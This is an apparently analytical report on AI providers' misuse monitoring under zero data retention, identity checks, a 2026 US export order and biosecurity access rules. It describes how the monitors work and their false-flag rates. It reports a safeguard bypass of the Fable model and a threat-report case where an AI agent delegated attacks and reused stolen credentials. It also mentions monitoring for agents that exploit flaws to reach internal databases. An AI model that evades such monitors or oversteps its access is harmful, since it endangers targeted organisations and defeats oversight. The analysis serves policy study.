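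On 1 September, when it launched the 5.1 models, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers hold the stored data themselves. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers would get zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, wrote that the company backed away after pushback from enterprises that could not easily use the models with sensitive information. PYMNTS gave the same explanation in its headline, *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. The word "Drops" in Willing's title is too strong because the rule remains the default.

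Anthropic was probably working on customer-held storage before OpenAI said anything in public, although its own announcement came two weeks after OpenAI's. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of several large US banks had spent months working on the design with Anthropic. The stopgap exemption looks more like a response to a competitor, because it needed little new engineering and took effect at once.

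That exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's August report, which called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". A few weeks later, Anthropic waived retention for the customers with the most sensitive data. It seems to have thought storage valuable but been willing to go without it for a few months to keep important customers. It may instead have judged these customers unlikely to misuse the models, but that would not address one of its main worries, which was that thieves would steal the logins of reputable firms like these.

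The position in early December is as follows:

- The 30-day rule applies by default to all six Covered Models.
- Eligible organisations can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ZDR for their own internal business applications. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts them, and others can ask. Anthropic says the arrangement is for a limited time and that it may change or withdraw it.
- EFS has launched, but only as a public beta, as Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on 24 November. It works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft's to follow.

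Anthropic aims EFS at organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult to let Anthropic store their data. Applicants cannot tell from this description whether they will qualify, and the sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that filling in the form does not guarantee access.

### Why look beyond single requests?

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios an example of misuse that is visible only across several requests. Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from a student, but together they look like preparation for a break-in.

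They also look like an ordinary week for a penetration tester, so somebody still has to find out who is asking.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot recognise behaviour over time unless it keeps some record of it. But that record need not include the text. Anthropic already kept classifier results under ZDR, so an attacker who tried 300 versions of a forbidden prompt might have left 300 suspicious scores.

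 The scores would not reveal a harmful project whose every step passes as harmless. For that, a monitor needs the content.

Stored prompts help detect only some uses of stolen logins. An unusual hour, country or volume of requests may expose a thief without anyone storing prompts. The text becomes useful when the thief works from a plausible address during office hours and asks for things the account's owner never would. The case for storing text is therefore strongest for patient, well-disguised misuse, which is presumably also the rarest kind.

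In its September announcement, Anthropic reported "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" over the preceding months, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of it involving enterprise customers' stolen credentials, but gave no counts. Its threat intelligence report that month was more concrete. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises one case from that report, an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

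So attacks that stretch over several sessions do happen. To justify this particular rule, one would also want to know whether the attackers used a ZDR customer's account, whether the checks on single requests missed them, and whether a week of storage would have been enough. Pogorelec's description of the case covers none of these points. The case would be a better argument for storing the prompts of new and unknown customers than for storing those of a bank that Anthropic has dealt with for years.

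### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Take an insurer that uses Fable through Anthropic's own platform and has switched on every part of EFS.

1. An employee, or an AI agent working for her, sends a prompt. Anthropic's real-time safeguards check it on its own, as before.
2. The prompt and the answer go to storage in the insurer's own cloud account, such as an Amazon S3 bucket. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.
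3. The insurer encrypts the data with its own keys, decides who may open it and sets up a log of who does.
4. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. They can also pick up an agent that exceeds its user's intentions, for instance by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database.
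5. If they find something, they create a Safety Case, a report that contains neither prompts nor responses. The insurer's security team collects it from storage or has it delivered to the system that gathers its other security alerts.
6. The team investigates, which will often mean opening the stored conversation.

For customers on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays within its environment. No employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can review the conversations, and Anthropic does not use them to train models or classifiers.

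The insurer's keys prevent people from reading the conversations, but the monitoring software can still read them, as it must to find patterns. The insurer could presumably use its keys to block the software too, but then it could hardly expect to keep using the model under EFS.

Customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options. If a customer chooses the storage but not the fully automated review, Anthropic's approved reviewers might therefore still read flagged conversations. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing, reading, writing and moving the data.

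Anthropic says that flags go directly to the customer. It does not say in its announcement whether it also learns that a flag exists, which matters if the customer is the one misusing the model. A front company run by criminals would receive a warning that the monitor had flagged its activity. This is probably one reason for checking which customers are eligible.

### How Private Safety Processing works

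OpenAI's default is much like Anthropic's. OpenAI keeps logs of API customers' prompts and responses for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and longer if the law requires it or it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Over the summer, the two companies differed mainly on whether an approved customer could opt out of this storage for the strongest models.

An OpenAI customer with ZDR and PSP provides its own storage, as under EFS, but PSP does not seem to record everything. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of OpenAI's implementation guide by the consultancy Convective, says the system keeps a conversation if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling policy picks it. Some ordinary conversations are therefore stored too.

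The system encrypts the selected prompt and response and writes them to the customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage, set to expire after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and each record's location, but no copy of the record. If the customer uses its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot open a record.

Automated systems then compare related conversations. When they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI began rolling PSP out to API customers in phases on 22 September.

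| | Anthropic's default rule | EFS with every option on | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company on Bedrock and Google Cloud | Customer's cloud account | Customer's cloud account |
| What the system stores | All prompts and answers | Prompts and answers, for a rolling window | Flagged conversations and a sample of others |
| Whose keys | The provider's, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Customer's | OpenAI's, plus the customer's if it turns them on |
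| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity |
| Who can read the text | A few approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after a flag | Customer's own staff | Customer's own staff |

In August, before EFS, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic has since moved at least as far as OpenAI, because under EFS the customer also gets the alert.

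He thought the architecture was perfectly feasible and that the difficulty was verification. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that OpenAI had not yet made the technical detail public when it previewed PSP. A customer can now see which records appear in its own storage, which is better than a promise, but it is harder for the customer to check what the monitoring software does with a record after decrypting it.

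One possible remedy is remote attestation, in which a computer proves to an outsider which program it is running. (This is unrelated to the statements that users sign.) Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such tools give stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals and software updates. Updates are difficult because proof about today's monitoring program doesn't cover next week's version.

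### The exceptions OpenAI reserves

Even after granting a customer ZDR, OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for it and to move the customer to one of two other arrangements.

- Under Private Retention, which OpenAI used to call Eyes Off, OpenAI keeps customer content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. No person reviews it unless the law requires that. OpenAI does not list any condition that must hold before it makes this change.
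- Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may store content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read it. OpenAI can impose this only if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

In both cases OpenAI must notify the customer in writing beforehand, though it does not say how far in advance. The notice helps protect privacy, since no customer moves from ZDR to human review without knowing, but it also makes a customer who is planning misuse harder to catch, because he can stop before the storage starts.

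Both arrangements also cover less of OpenAI's service than ZDR does. Thirteen of the endpoints in OpenAI's documentation (the addresses through which software reaches different functions) support ZDR, some with limitations, but only three support Private Retention or Safety Retention. A company that OpenAI moves to either one might have to rebuild anything that relies on the other endpoints, such as audio transcription. Hospitals' health-data agreements with OpenAI continue to cover eligible endpoints under either arrangement.

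OpenAI also keeps an uploaded image for manual review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in it, regardless of the customer's settings. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

OpenAI's approach intrudes less on the typical ZDR customer than Anthropic's original rule did, but it is harder to plan for. Anthropic published a list of models that anyone could read before signing a contract, whereas OpenAI can change one customer's terms for one model by sending a letter. Ansari finds that the law on monitoring queries is less developed than the technology, so a customer that wants firmer limits will mostly have to negotiate them.

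### Must a customer act on a flag?

Neither company has announced a general duty for customers to investigate flags or report back on them. Anthropic says customers control how the data is reviewed and their staff take over once a flag arrives. OpenAI says customers "can" investigate alerts and can choose to share information to appeal or to help with an investigation. A customer's contract might go further.

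In practice, customers with ZDR have good reason to investigate an alert. OpenAI makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies and for meeting any legal reporting requirements. It can also suspend an account based on the alert, and a customer that has not investigated will have little to say in its defence.

For organisations in OpenAI's vetted cybersecurity programme, an alert could trigger their contractual duty to report suspected misuse of credentials. A security team alerted to a stolen login would find it hard to claim that it suspected nothing. The customer would have to report even though OpenAI would already know the alert's category.

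A different problem for Anthropic is that if no one has to act on a Safety Case, a busy customer can leave them unread, and the monitoring then protects no one. Large banks will presumably read theirs, since they already watch for misconduct by insiders. Gogia thinks zero retention has moved the burden of investigation to the customer.

### How many flags would be false?

The size of that burden depends on how rare misuse is. The figures below are invented, because neither company appears to have published its own.

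Suppose 10,000 people at a bank use the model, and dishonest staff or thieves are misusing five of the accounts.

 

In a given month the monitor flags 90% of the misused accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

- True flags: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- False flags: 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The security team receives about 104 flags, of which 4 or 5 are real. The monitor correctly clears 99% of honest users, but roughly 96% of its flags are still wrong because honest users far outnumber dishonest ones.

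Better detection would hardly change this, because a monitor that caught all five would still produce 100 false flags. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help far more. It would leave about ten false flags, so nearly a third of all flags would be real.

The false flags would cluster among employees who test the bank's defences, because their prompts resemble an attacker's. The same few dozen people would probably be flagged repeatedly. If the flags fell at random instead, about 11% of the honest employees would receive at least one in a year.

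Monitoring is still useful, because a large bank can work through a hundred flags a month and five misused accounts could do serious damage. But a flag on its own is weak evidence. If the bank suspended everyone flagged, it would suspend more than 20 honest people for each real misuser. OpenAI sees only the category and severity, so it can't tell honest users from misusers without the customer's help, although it could reserve suspension for the most severe alerts.

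### What customer-held storage solves, and what remains

A regulated firm that stores the data itself avoids adding another company that holds sensitive data, which can require notifying every client and amending contracts. Some material, such as drug-safety reports or privileged legal documents, may also be restricted to people with the right training and clearance, which Anthropic's reviewers do not have. Wells Fargo, one of the banks involved in the design, says its logs now stay "in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys".

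The record still exists, however. The Stack observed in September that EFS requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Some companies chose ZDR because they wanted no record, and they now have to create one, pay for it and secure it. Convective makes a similar point about PSP customers, who may hold up to 30 days of encrypted conversations and have to cover them in their own retention policies. A court may also demand such a record, wherever it is stored.

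Splitting the data among customers could also make misuse harder to detect. Anthropic argued for storage partly because misuse can spread over several accounts. If those accounts belong to five companies, each with its own storage, somebody has to compare the data from all five to see the pattern. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement whether EFS allows this comparison.

Employees may be worse off under EFS. Under the default rule, the person who reads a flagged conversation is a stranger at Anthropic, and a tamper-proof log records each reading. Under EFS, the reader is someone from the employee's own company, which also sets up the log. If an analyst had asked the model how to word a complaint about her manager, and a false flag later sent a reviewer to her conversations, she might well prefer that the reviewer be a stranger. Neither company's announcement mentions telling employees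 that a colleague has read their prompts. An employer can choose to restrict its reviewers and tell staff what the reviewers may look at.

Small users mostly do not have this choice. More than 100 customers helped Anthropic design EFS, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. A therapist or a two-partner law firm may have equally strict confidentiality duties, but is more likely to be on an ordinary plan, where the provider holds the data. Neither ZDR nor PSP is available on OpenAI's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. A small firm that uses the API would still need approval, a cloud account with properly managed keys, and someone to handle the alerts.

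Sending flags to the customer works only if someone other than the suspect receives them, which is impossible in a one-person practice. That explains some of this exclusion, but not why a ten-person clinic with a separate compliance officer should have to wait. The clinic's best chance may be to buy a product built on Claude from a larger company. Anthropic lets some of these companies extend the temporary ZDR option to their eligible business customers and says it is working to add more products.

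## Identity checks and the June 2026 order against foreign users

Since April 2026, Anthropic has also asked some people with ordinary Claude accounts to show a passport or other photo ID. In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Some observers concluded that better identity checks would have kept the models running for Americans.

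### Checks on Claude accounts

Anthropic checks users' identities through Persona, a San Francisco company. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask users for ID when they try to use "certain capabilities", during routine integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. That wording is broad, but in April a spokesperson said the checks applied to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse (Business Today, 2026). In June, Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar wrote that they applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. TechCrunch's *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026) reports that Anthropic would not say how many users this included.

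As in the cybersecurity programme, the user shows a physical ID and sometimes takes a selfie. Under the privacy policy in force since 8 July, Anthropic can collect an image of the ID, its number, the user's date of birth, a template of their facial geometry, and the result of the check. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes this list and describes complaints about Persona. Founders Fund backs Persona and also invests in Anthropic.

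Persona holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic's staff can view the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic does not copy the images to its own systems. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, but its help page does not specify a period, and a spokesperson did not immediately give TechCrunch one. A short period appears possible, since the games company Roblox, which also uses Persona, says its users' images are deleted immediately after processing.

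Users who fail the identity check get several more attempts and can then contact Anthropic through a form. Common causes of failure are blurry photos and expired documents. The help page does not explain whether someone who never passes loses one capability or the whole account. A ban is a separate decision with its own appeal form.

The new privacy terms apply to the Free, Pro and Max plans, but not to Team, Enterprise or the developer platform, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Business users can still face identity checks. The vetted cybersecurity programme has its own, and Anthropic's help page now asks anyone verifying on behalf of an organisation for their own ID and the same company details as that programme. An earlier version of the page mentioned only individuals and let them use a computer's webcam, but the current instructions call for a phone.

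The case for checking flagged accounts is reasonable. A banned fraudster can open a new email address in a minute but would find it harder to get another passport with a matching face. If Shihipar's description is accurate, the check also lets some honest users clear themselves. But the published triggers are much broader than that description, which weakens the case.

### Practice at OpenAI and Google

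OpenAI started earlier, in April 2025, when it introduced an identity check for organisations that wanted its advanced models through the API, as described in Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). It may now require verification for "certain products, features, models, or programs", according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. It can check a business against registration or tax records, ask what the business plans to do with its models, and screen it for risk.

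Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which is awkward for a consultant with several clients. OpenAI doesn't manually override results or give further details about a decision, although some applicants can retry or appeal. Those who fail keep the access they already had, a useful protection that Anthropic's help page doesn't include.

The ID must come from a country that OpenAI supports. When OpenAI announced the original check, Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* described blocking developers in hostile countries as one likely purpose. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asked whether a Russian passport would disqualify its holder regardless of where they lived. The question is fair because a passport shows nationality rather than residence, and a Russian engineer may have lived in Berlin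 for ten years. OpenAI now lists residence permits among its accepted documents, which might help someone in that position.

Google's checks seem to depend more on payment and age than on which model someone uses. *Verify your identity or payment info*, which covers Google's services generally, says users may have to provide a government ID, proof of address and an image of their payment method, for instance after unusual transactions. These checks can still affect developers. One user complaining about AI Studio, Google's site for building with its Gemini models, refused to supply an ID or credit card to prove their age. In *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending*, another developer feared missing a hackathon deadline, but the error message pointed to an empty credit balance, so the pending check may not have caused the block.

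### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, it received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before it gave any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

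That evening, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for every customer. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in Fortune shortly after midnight, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Claude Opus 4.8 and the other older models stayed available.

According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The immediate cause of the order was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the flaw enabled a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It later tested eight other models, including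 its own Haiku 4.5, and found that all eight could reproduce the one working exploit in the report.

If those tests were right, the order kept foreigners from help they could get elsewhere. The government might still have had a legitimate security concern, as Christakis allows in *The Anthropic episode*, but the letter gave Anthropic no specific details of it.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained blocked. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because Commerce could name everyone who would get it.

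Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, the date given in both Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Miller's Fox Business article *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, as Bove confirmed that day in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Mythos was still limited to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about restoring other partners' access.

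Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to some future models and their safeguards. None of its published commitments involved checking users' nationality.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which control what Americans may send abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first making a public rule.

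These regulations can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If a company in Ohio shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents, so the same engineer could see the technology once she had a green card.

A deemed export requires the company to "release" technology or source code. It is doubtful whether a chatbot's answer counts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never see the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), its architecture or its source code. In 2016, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes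 work out the source code from it.

The government could reply in two ways. First, a foreign laboratory can ask a model many questions and train its own model on the answers, so access might eventually transfer some of the technology. Second, an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to build or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this arguably covers some dangerous outputs. But to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would then have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those outputs, which was the fact in dispute.

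In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

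The provisions in the letter were also a poor fit. One concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but Commerce applied it to every foreign person worldwide. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the required notice and interagency process. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

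The critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary use, though the government's case would be much stronger if someone obtained the weights. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the order a week later, but that did not settle whether the department had the power to issue it.

### Would verified nationality have spared Americans?

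When the revised privacy policy attracted attention, Techzine suggested that the ID checks might be intended to bring the blocked models back. The best support for this idea is Anthropic's explanation that it had shut everyone out because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

The dates make that unlikely. Anthropic published the policy on 8 June, four days before Lutnick's letter, according to PPC Land. Shihipar called the checks "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout". He also said the company had updated them on 17 June, during the shutdown, so the suspicion was understandable. Tech Jacks Solutions, a small website, reported that Fable had returned on 18 June with nationality controls, but later withdrew the claim.

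Whatever their purpose, the checks could have spared most Americans only if Anthropic had verified nearly all its users well before June, because it could not have collected passports from tens of millions of people on a Friday evening. That would have meant requiring ID from everyone for a product that people use for everyday tasks such as planning holidays and fixing spreadsheets.

An ordinary identity check also wouldn't have shown whether the order barred a user. An American driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship. A passport does, but the order did not bar permanent residents of the United States, and an Indian passport doesn't show whether its holder is one. Anthropic would have needed immigration papers as well.

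Business accounts are even harder to check. A software firm in Ohio might have 200 employees, twelve of them on work visas. Anthropic might have verified the director who opened the account, but it wouldn't know who was using it. The firm might also run a support chatbot that sends Fable questions from customers, including some who live in Toronto. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, warned that compliance might extend to internal tools, autonomous agents and anything else that reached the models indirectly. The Ohio firm would have had to sort its staff, contractors and customers by nationality, and Anthropic would have had to take the firm's word for the result. Because criminal penalties were possible, Anthropic might have cut off business customers even if they had done this.

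Verifying nationality could therefore have protected some Americans with personal accounts, and perhaps a few firms that could vouch for every user, but it would not have protected domestic users in general.

It also would not have addressed the reported problem. A jailbreak works just as well for an American, and a foreign intelligence service could use a stolen American account. Commerce later moved away from restricting access by nationality. On 26 June it approved access for organisations, including their foreign employees, and on 30 June it lifted the controls for everyone after Anthropic had improved its safeguards.

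A working nationality filter might even have made the ban last longer. The total shutdown hurt American customers, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a prolonged ban could weaken confidence in the US AI industry. If Americans had kept their access, officials would have faced less pressure to restore it for anyone else and had less reason to hesitate before issuing another order.

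### Who would pay for a nationality rule?

Anthropic's foreign researchers lost permission to use the models for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that such controls could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and could make recruiting from abroad harder. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories would go home. Two weeks was probably too short to test his prediction, but a lasting rule would give those researchers a reason to consider leaving.

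Greenberg Traurig advised clients to work out which of their users were foreign nationals and whether those users had access to the models. If such a rule stayed in force, two engineers working side by side at one of these companies could have different tools because one had a green card and the other was still waiting for hers. The second engineer might then seem slower at her next performance review, and a manager might hesitate to hire another person on a visa.

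Some people would fail an identity check for reasons unrelated to their nationality. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts digital driving licences, photocopies or temporary paper licences. Someone waiting for a replacement card could be unable to pass the check for weeks, even if nobody doubted who she was. Anthropic's current instructions are also written for people who have a phone with a camera.

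A nationality rule would also shut out some Americans who have never had a passport, even though it was supposed to spare domestic users. They could pass the identity check with a state ID and still be unable to show Anthropic that they were citizens.

### From preventing abuse to enforcing nationality

Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it used Persona's records to sort users in June, and shutting everyone out suggests that it did not try. But if a user submitted a passport, the image already shows their citizenship, so Anthropic could reuse it to apply a nationality rule without asking them for anything more.

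Anthropic's promises would not clearly prevent this. The company writes on a help page that it uses verification data only to confirm who someone is "and not for any other purposes", but later on the same page it adds that the data also serves "our legal and safety obligations". An export order creates a legal obligation, so Anthropic could argue that checking the passports was consistent with what it had told users, though someone who had shown a passport to clear a false fraud flag would probably disagree.

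Providers have a reason to prepare for another order. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary testing process in the 2 June executive order. A provider that wants to avoid another worldwide shutdown might start recording citizenship before any law requires it. That would be sensible for the provider, even if it later made a ban on foreigners easier to enforce.

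How long the provider keeps the documents therefore matters. If Persona deleted each image within a day and kept only the fact that the user had passed, Anthropic could not use the old passports to comply with a later order. It would have to ask again, and users would at least know what they were being asked for and could refuse. In the earlier edition of its help page, Anthropic said that Persona had to delete data within limits that Anthropic set. In the current edition, Anthropic says only that it decides how long to keep the data.

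## Access to biological AI tools and the precedent of pathogen research rules

Providers ask biologists who apply for access about their institution, and often about their project, because a passport confirms an applicant's identity but not whether they work in a real laboratory or are accountable to anyone there. Some access schemes cover general models such as Claude, while others cover biological AI tools, which developers train on biological data to predict or design things like proteins and viruses.

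American microbiologists who work with anthrax, Ebola or plague have faced stricter rules than these for more than twenty years. The federal select agent rules are the closest precedent for security duties on individual researchers, and they have been in force long enough that there is some evidence of the burdens they impose.

### NTI's four risk levels

Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello wrote the January 2026 framework for NTI after interviewing tool developers, funders and biosecurity experts. The framework is voluntary and sorts tools into four levels, mainly by how much each could help someone cause harm. It then distinguishes two ways of using the tools.

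A scientist who downloads the full model, including its code, training data and weights, can remove its safeguards and pass copies to anyone. The developer cannot then recall the model. If she uses it through an API, the model stays on a computer that the developer or a host controls, and somebody can watch for odd requests. Above the lowest level, API access therefore requires only the checks required for a download one level down.

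| Risk level | Example | To download the full model | To use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or DNA sequences, not validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Such users, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
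| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Such users, with a specific project that requires it | Such users, with a reason to use the tool |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a scientist needs a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. To show a reason for using them, she passes a stricter identity check, such as a video call or a government ID, and shows that she belongs to the scientific community, for instance through her publications. She may also have to complete misuse training, if it exists. For a specific project, the developer checks her plans against evidence such as grant documents or asks a colleague who knows the work.

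Suppose a virologist in Nairobi wants to use a level 4 tool to design a vaccine. To use it through an API, she might only need to provide her ID and a few papers. To run the model on her own university's computers, she also has to document the project and accept a licence that forbids her to share the model.

NTI would like biosecurity experts to help choose a tool's level, but concedes that many developers lack both the expertise and the money for a full assessment. These developers would have to rate their own tools, using a list of misuse scenarios and three warning signs: new experimental data, novel designs, and an ability to generalise across many organisms. A developer who wants a large audience has a reason to choose the lower level. The warning signs are also open to interpretation. The table's level 2 example is a model that generalises very widely, but it stays at level 2 because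 nobody has validated its output in a laboratory, which one successful experiment could change.

### Logs and fair access

Monitoring under the framework can be as simple as counting a user's queries. A host might ask a heavy user for more proof of identity, or flag a request for designs related to a dangerous pathogen. After flagging a request, the host can log it, contact the user or refuse the output. A few project participants suggested links to the police where warranted. Carter and Butchello leave these choices to each host, so a scientist could face quite different monitoring on two similar tools.

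Fairness is a concern partly because the usual signs of legitimacy favour rich, established universities. A new institute in a poor country may have no familiar name and few publications, so the framework accepts a reasonable explanation in place of some of the standard evidence. One interviewee wanted a person rather than software to judge such explanations. API access also helps small laboratories, which may be unable to run a large model even when it is free to download.

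A reviewer who can use flexible judgement to accept an unusual explanation from an honest scientist can also be fooled by a good liar, or reject an explanation out of unease about the scientist's country. Identification also carries risks for honest scientists. One interviewee warned that some might withhold their names for fear that their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

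Even the top level requires less than DNA synthesis companies often do. When a customer orders a sequence that resembles part of a pathogen, the company may ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. The difference is sensible because a design is harmless until somebody makes it, and the synthesis company has a second chance to stop an attacker. But that check is imperfect. Microsoft researchers tested whether AI tools could disguise dangerous sequences from the companies' screening, and considered some of their own data and tools risky enough to put behind tiered access.

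### What OpenAI offers life scientists

OpenAI has several routes for biologists. The broadest covers its mainline models, and the terms appear in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Many of the clauses match its cybersecurity addendum, but three are different or go further:

- The organisation may use the programme only for the institutionally authorised research that it described in its approved application. A laboratory with approval to develop malaria tests would presumably have to tell OpenAI before it moved on to a vaccine.
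- It must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse, unauthorised access or breach of the terms.
- The form asks it to attest to controls against insiders. These include channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks "where appropriate", and a named person who watches for insider threats.

A drug company probably has most of this already, but a university department with four professors and a shared administrator probably does not. Applicants are supposed to tick the statements on the form that apply to them, so it is unclear whether a department that leaves one blank can still get access.

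OpenAI's terms are stricter than NTI's framework in one respect. Carter and Butchello would require a specific project only from someone who wants to download a level 4 tool. OpenAI limits organisations to the research in their applications even on hosted mainline models, which it can monitor and switch off. The models differ, and a general model can both design a molecule and explain a laboratory procedure, but the restriction still seems burdensome for researchers whose questions often change from week to week.

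OpenAI can also change these terms by posting a new version on the application page, and the changes normally take effect immediately. Customers accept the changes by continuing to use the programme, even if no one in the laboratory has seen them.

OpenAI runs a separate scheme for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the model launched in April as a preview for selected enterprise customers, and that access was for organisations that work to improve human health and have strong security and governance. OpenAI's *Request access* form describes a limited release to eligible institutions. Academic laboratories at US universities can now apply through their own plan, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, but the virologist in Nairobi does not qualify for that plan, regardless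 of her publication record.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a third route, for selected institutions that already have service agreements. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", so approved institutions get more detailed answers on topics with both helpful and harmful uses. OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weapons and monitors for abuse.

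### What Anthropic offers

Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Fable redirect life sciences research and development questions to its less powerful Opus models. In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted seats to scientists around the world, with eligibility based on a verified lead researcher at an academic or non-profit institution. Biologists and chemists could join but remained limited to Opus, so even a verified professor of biochemistry could not use Fable for biochemistry.

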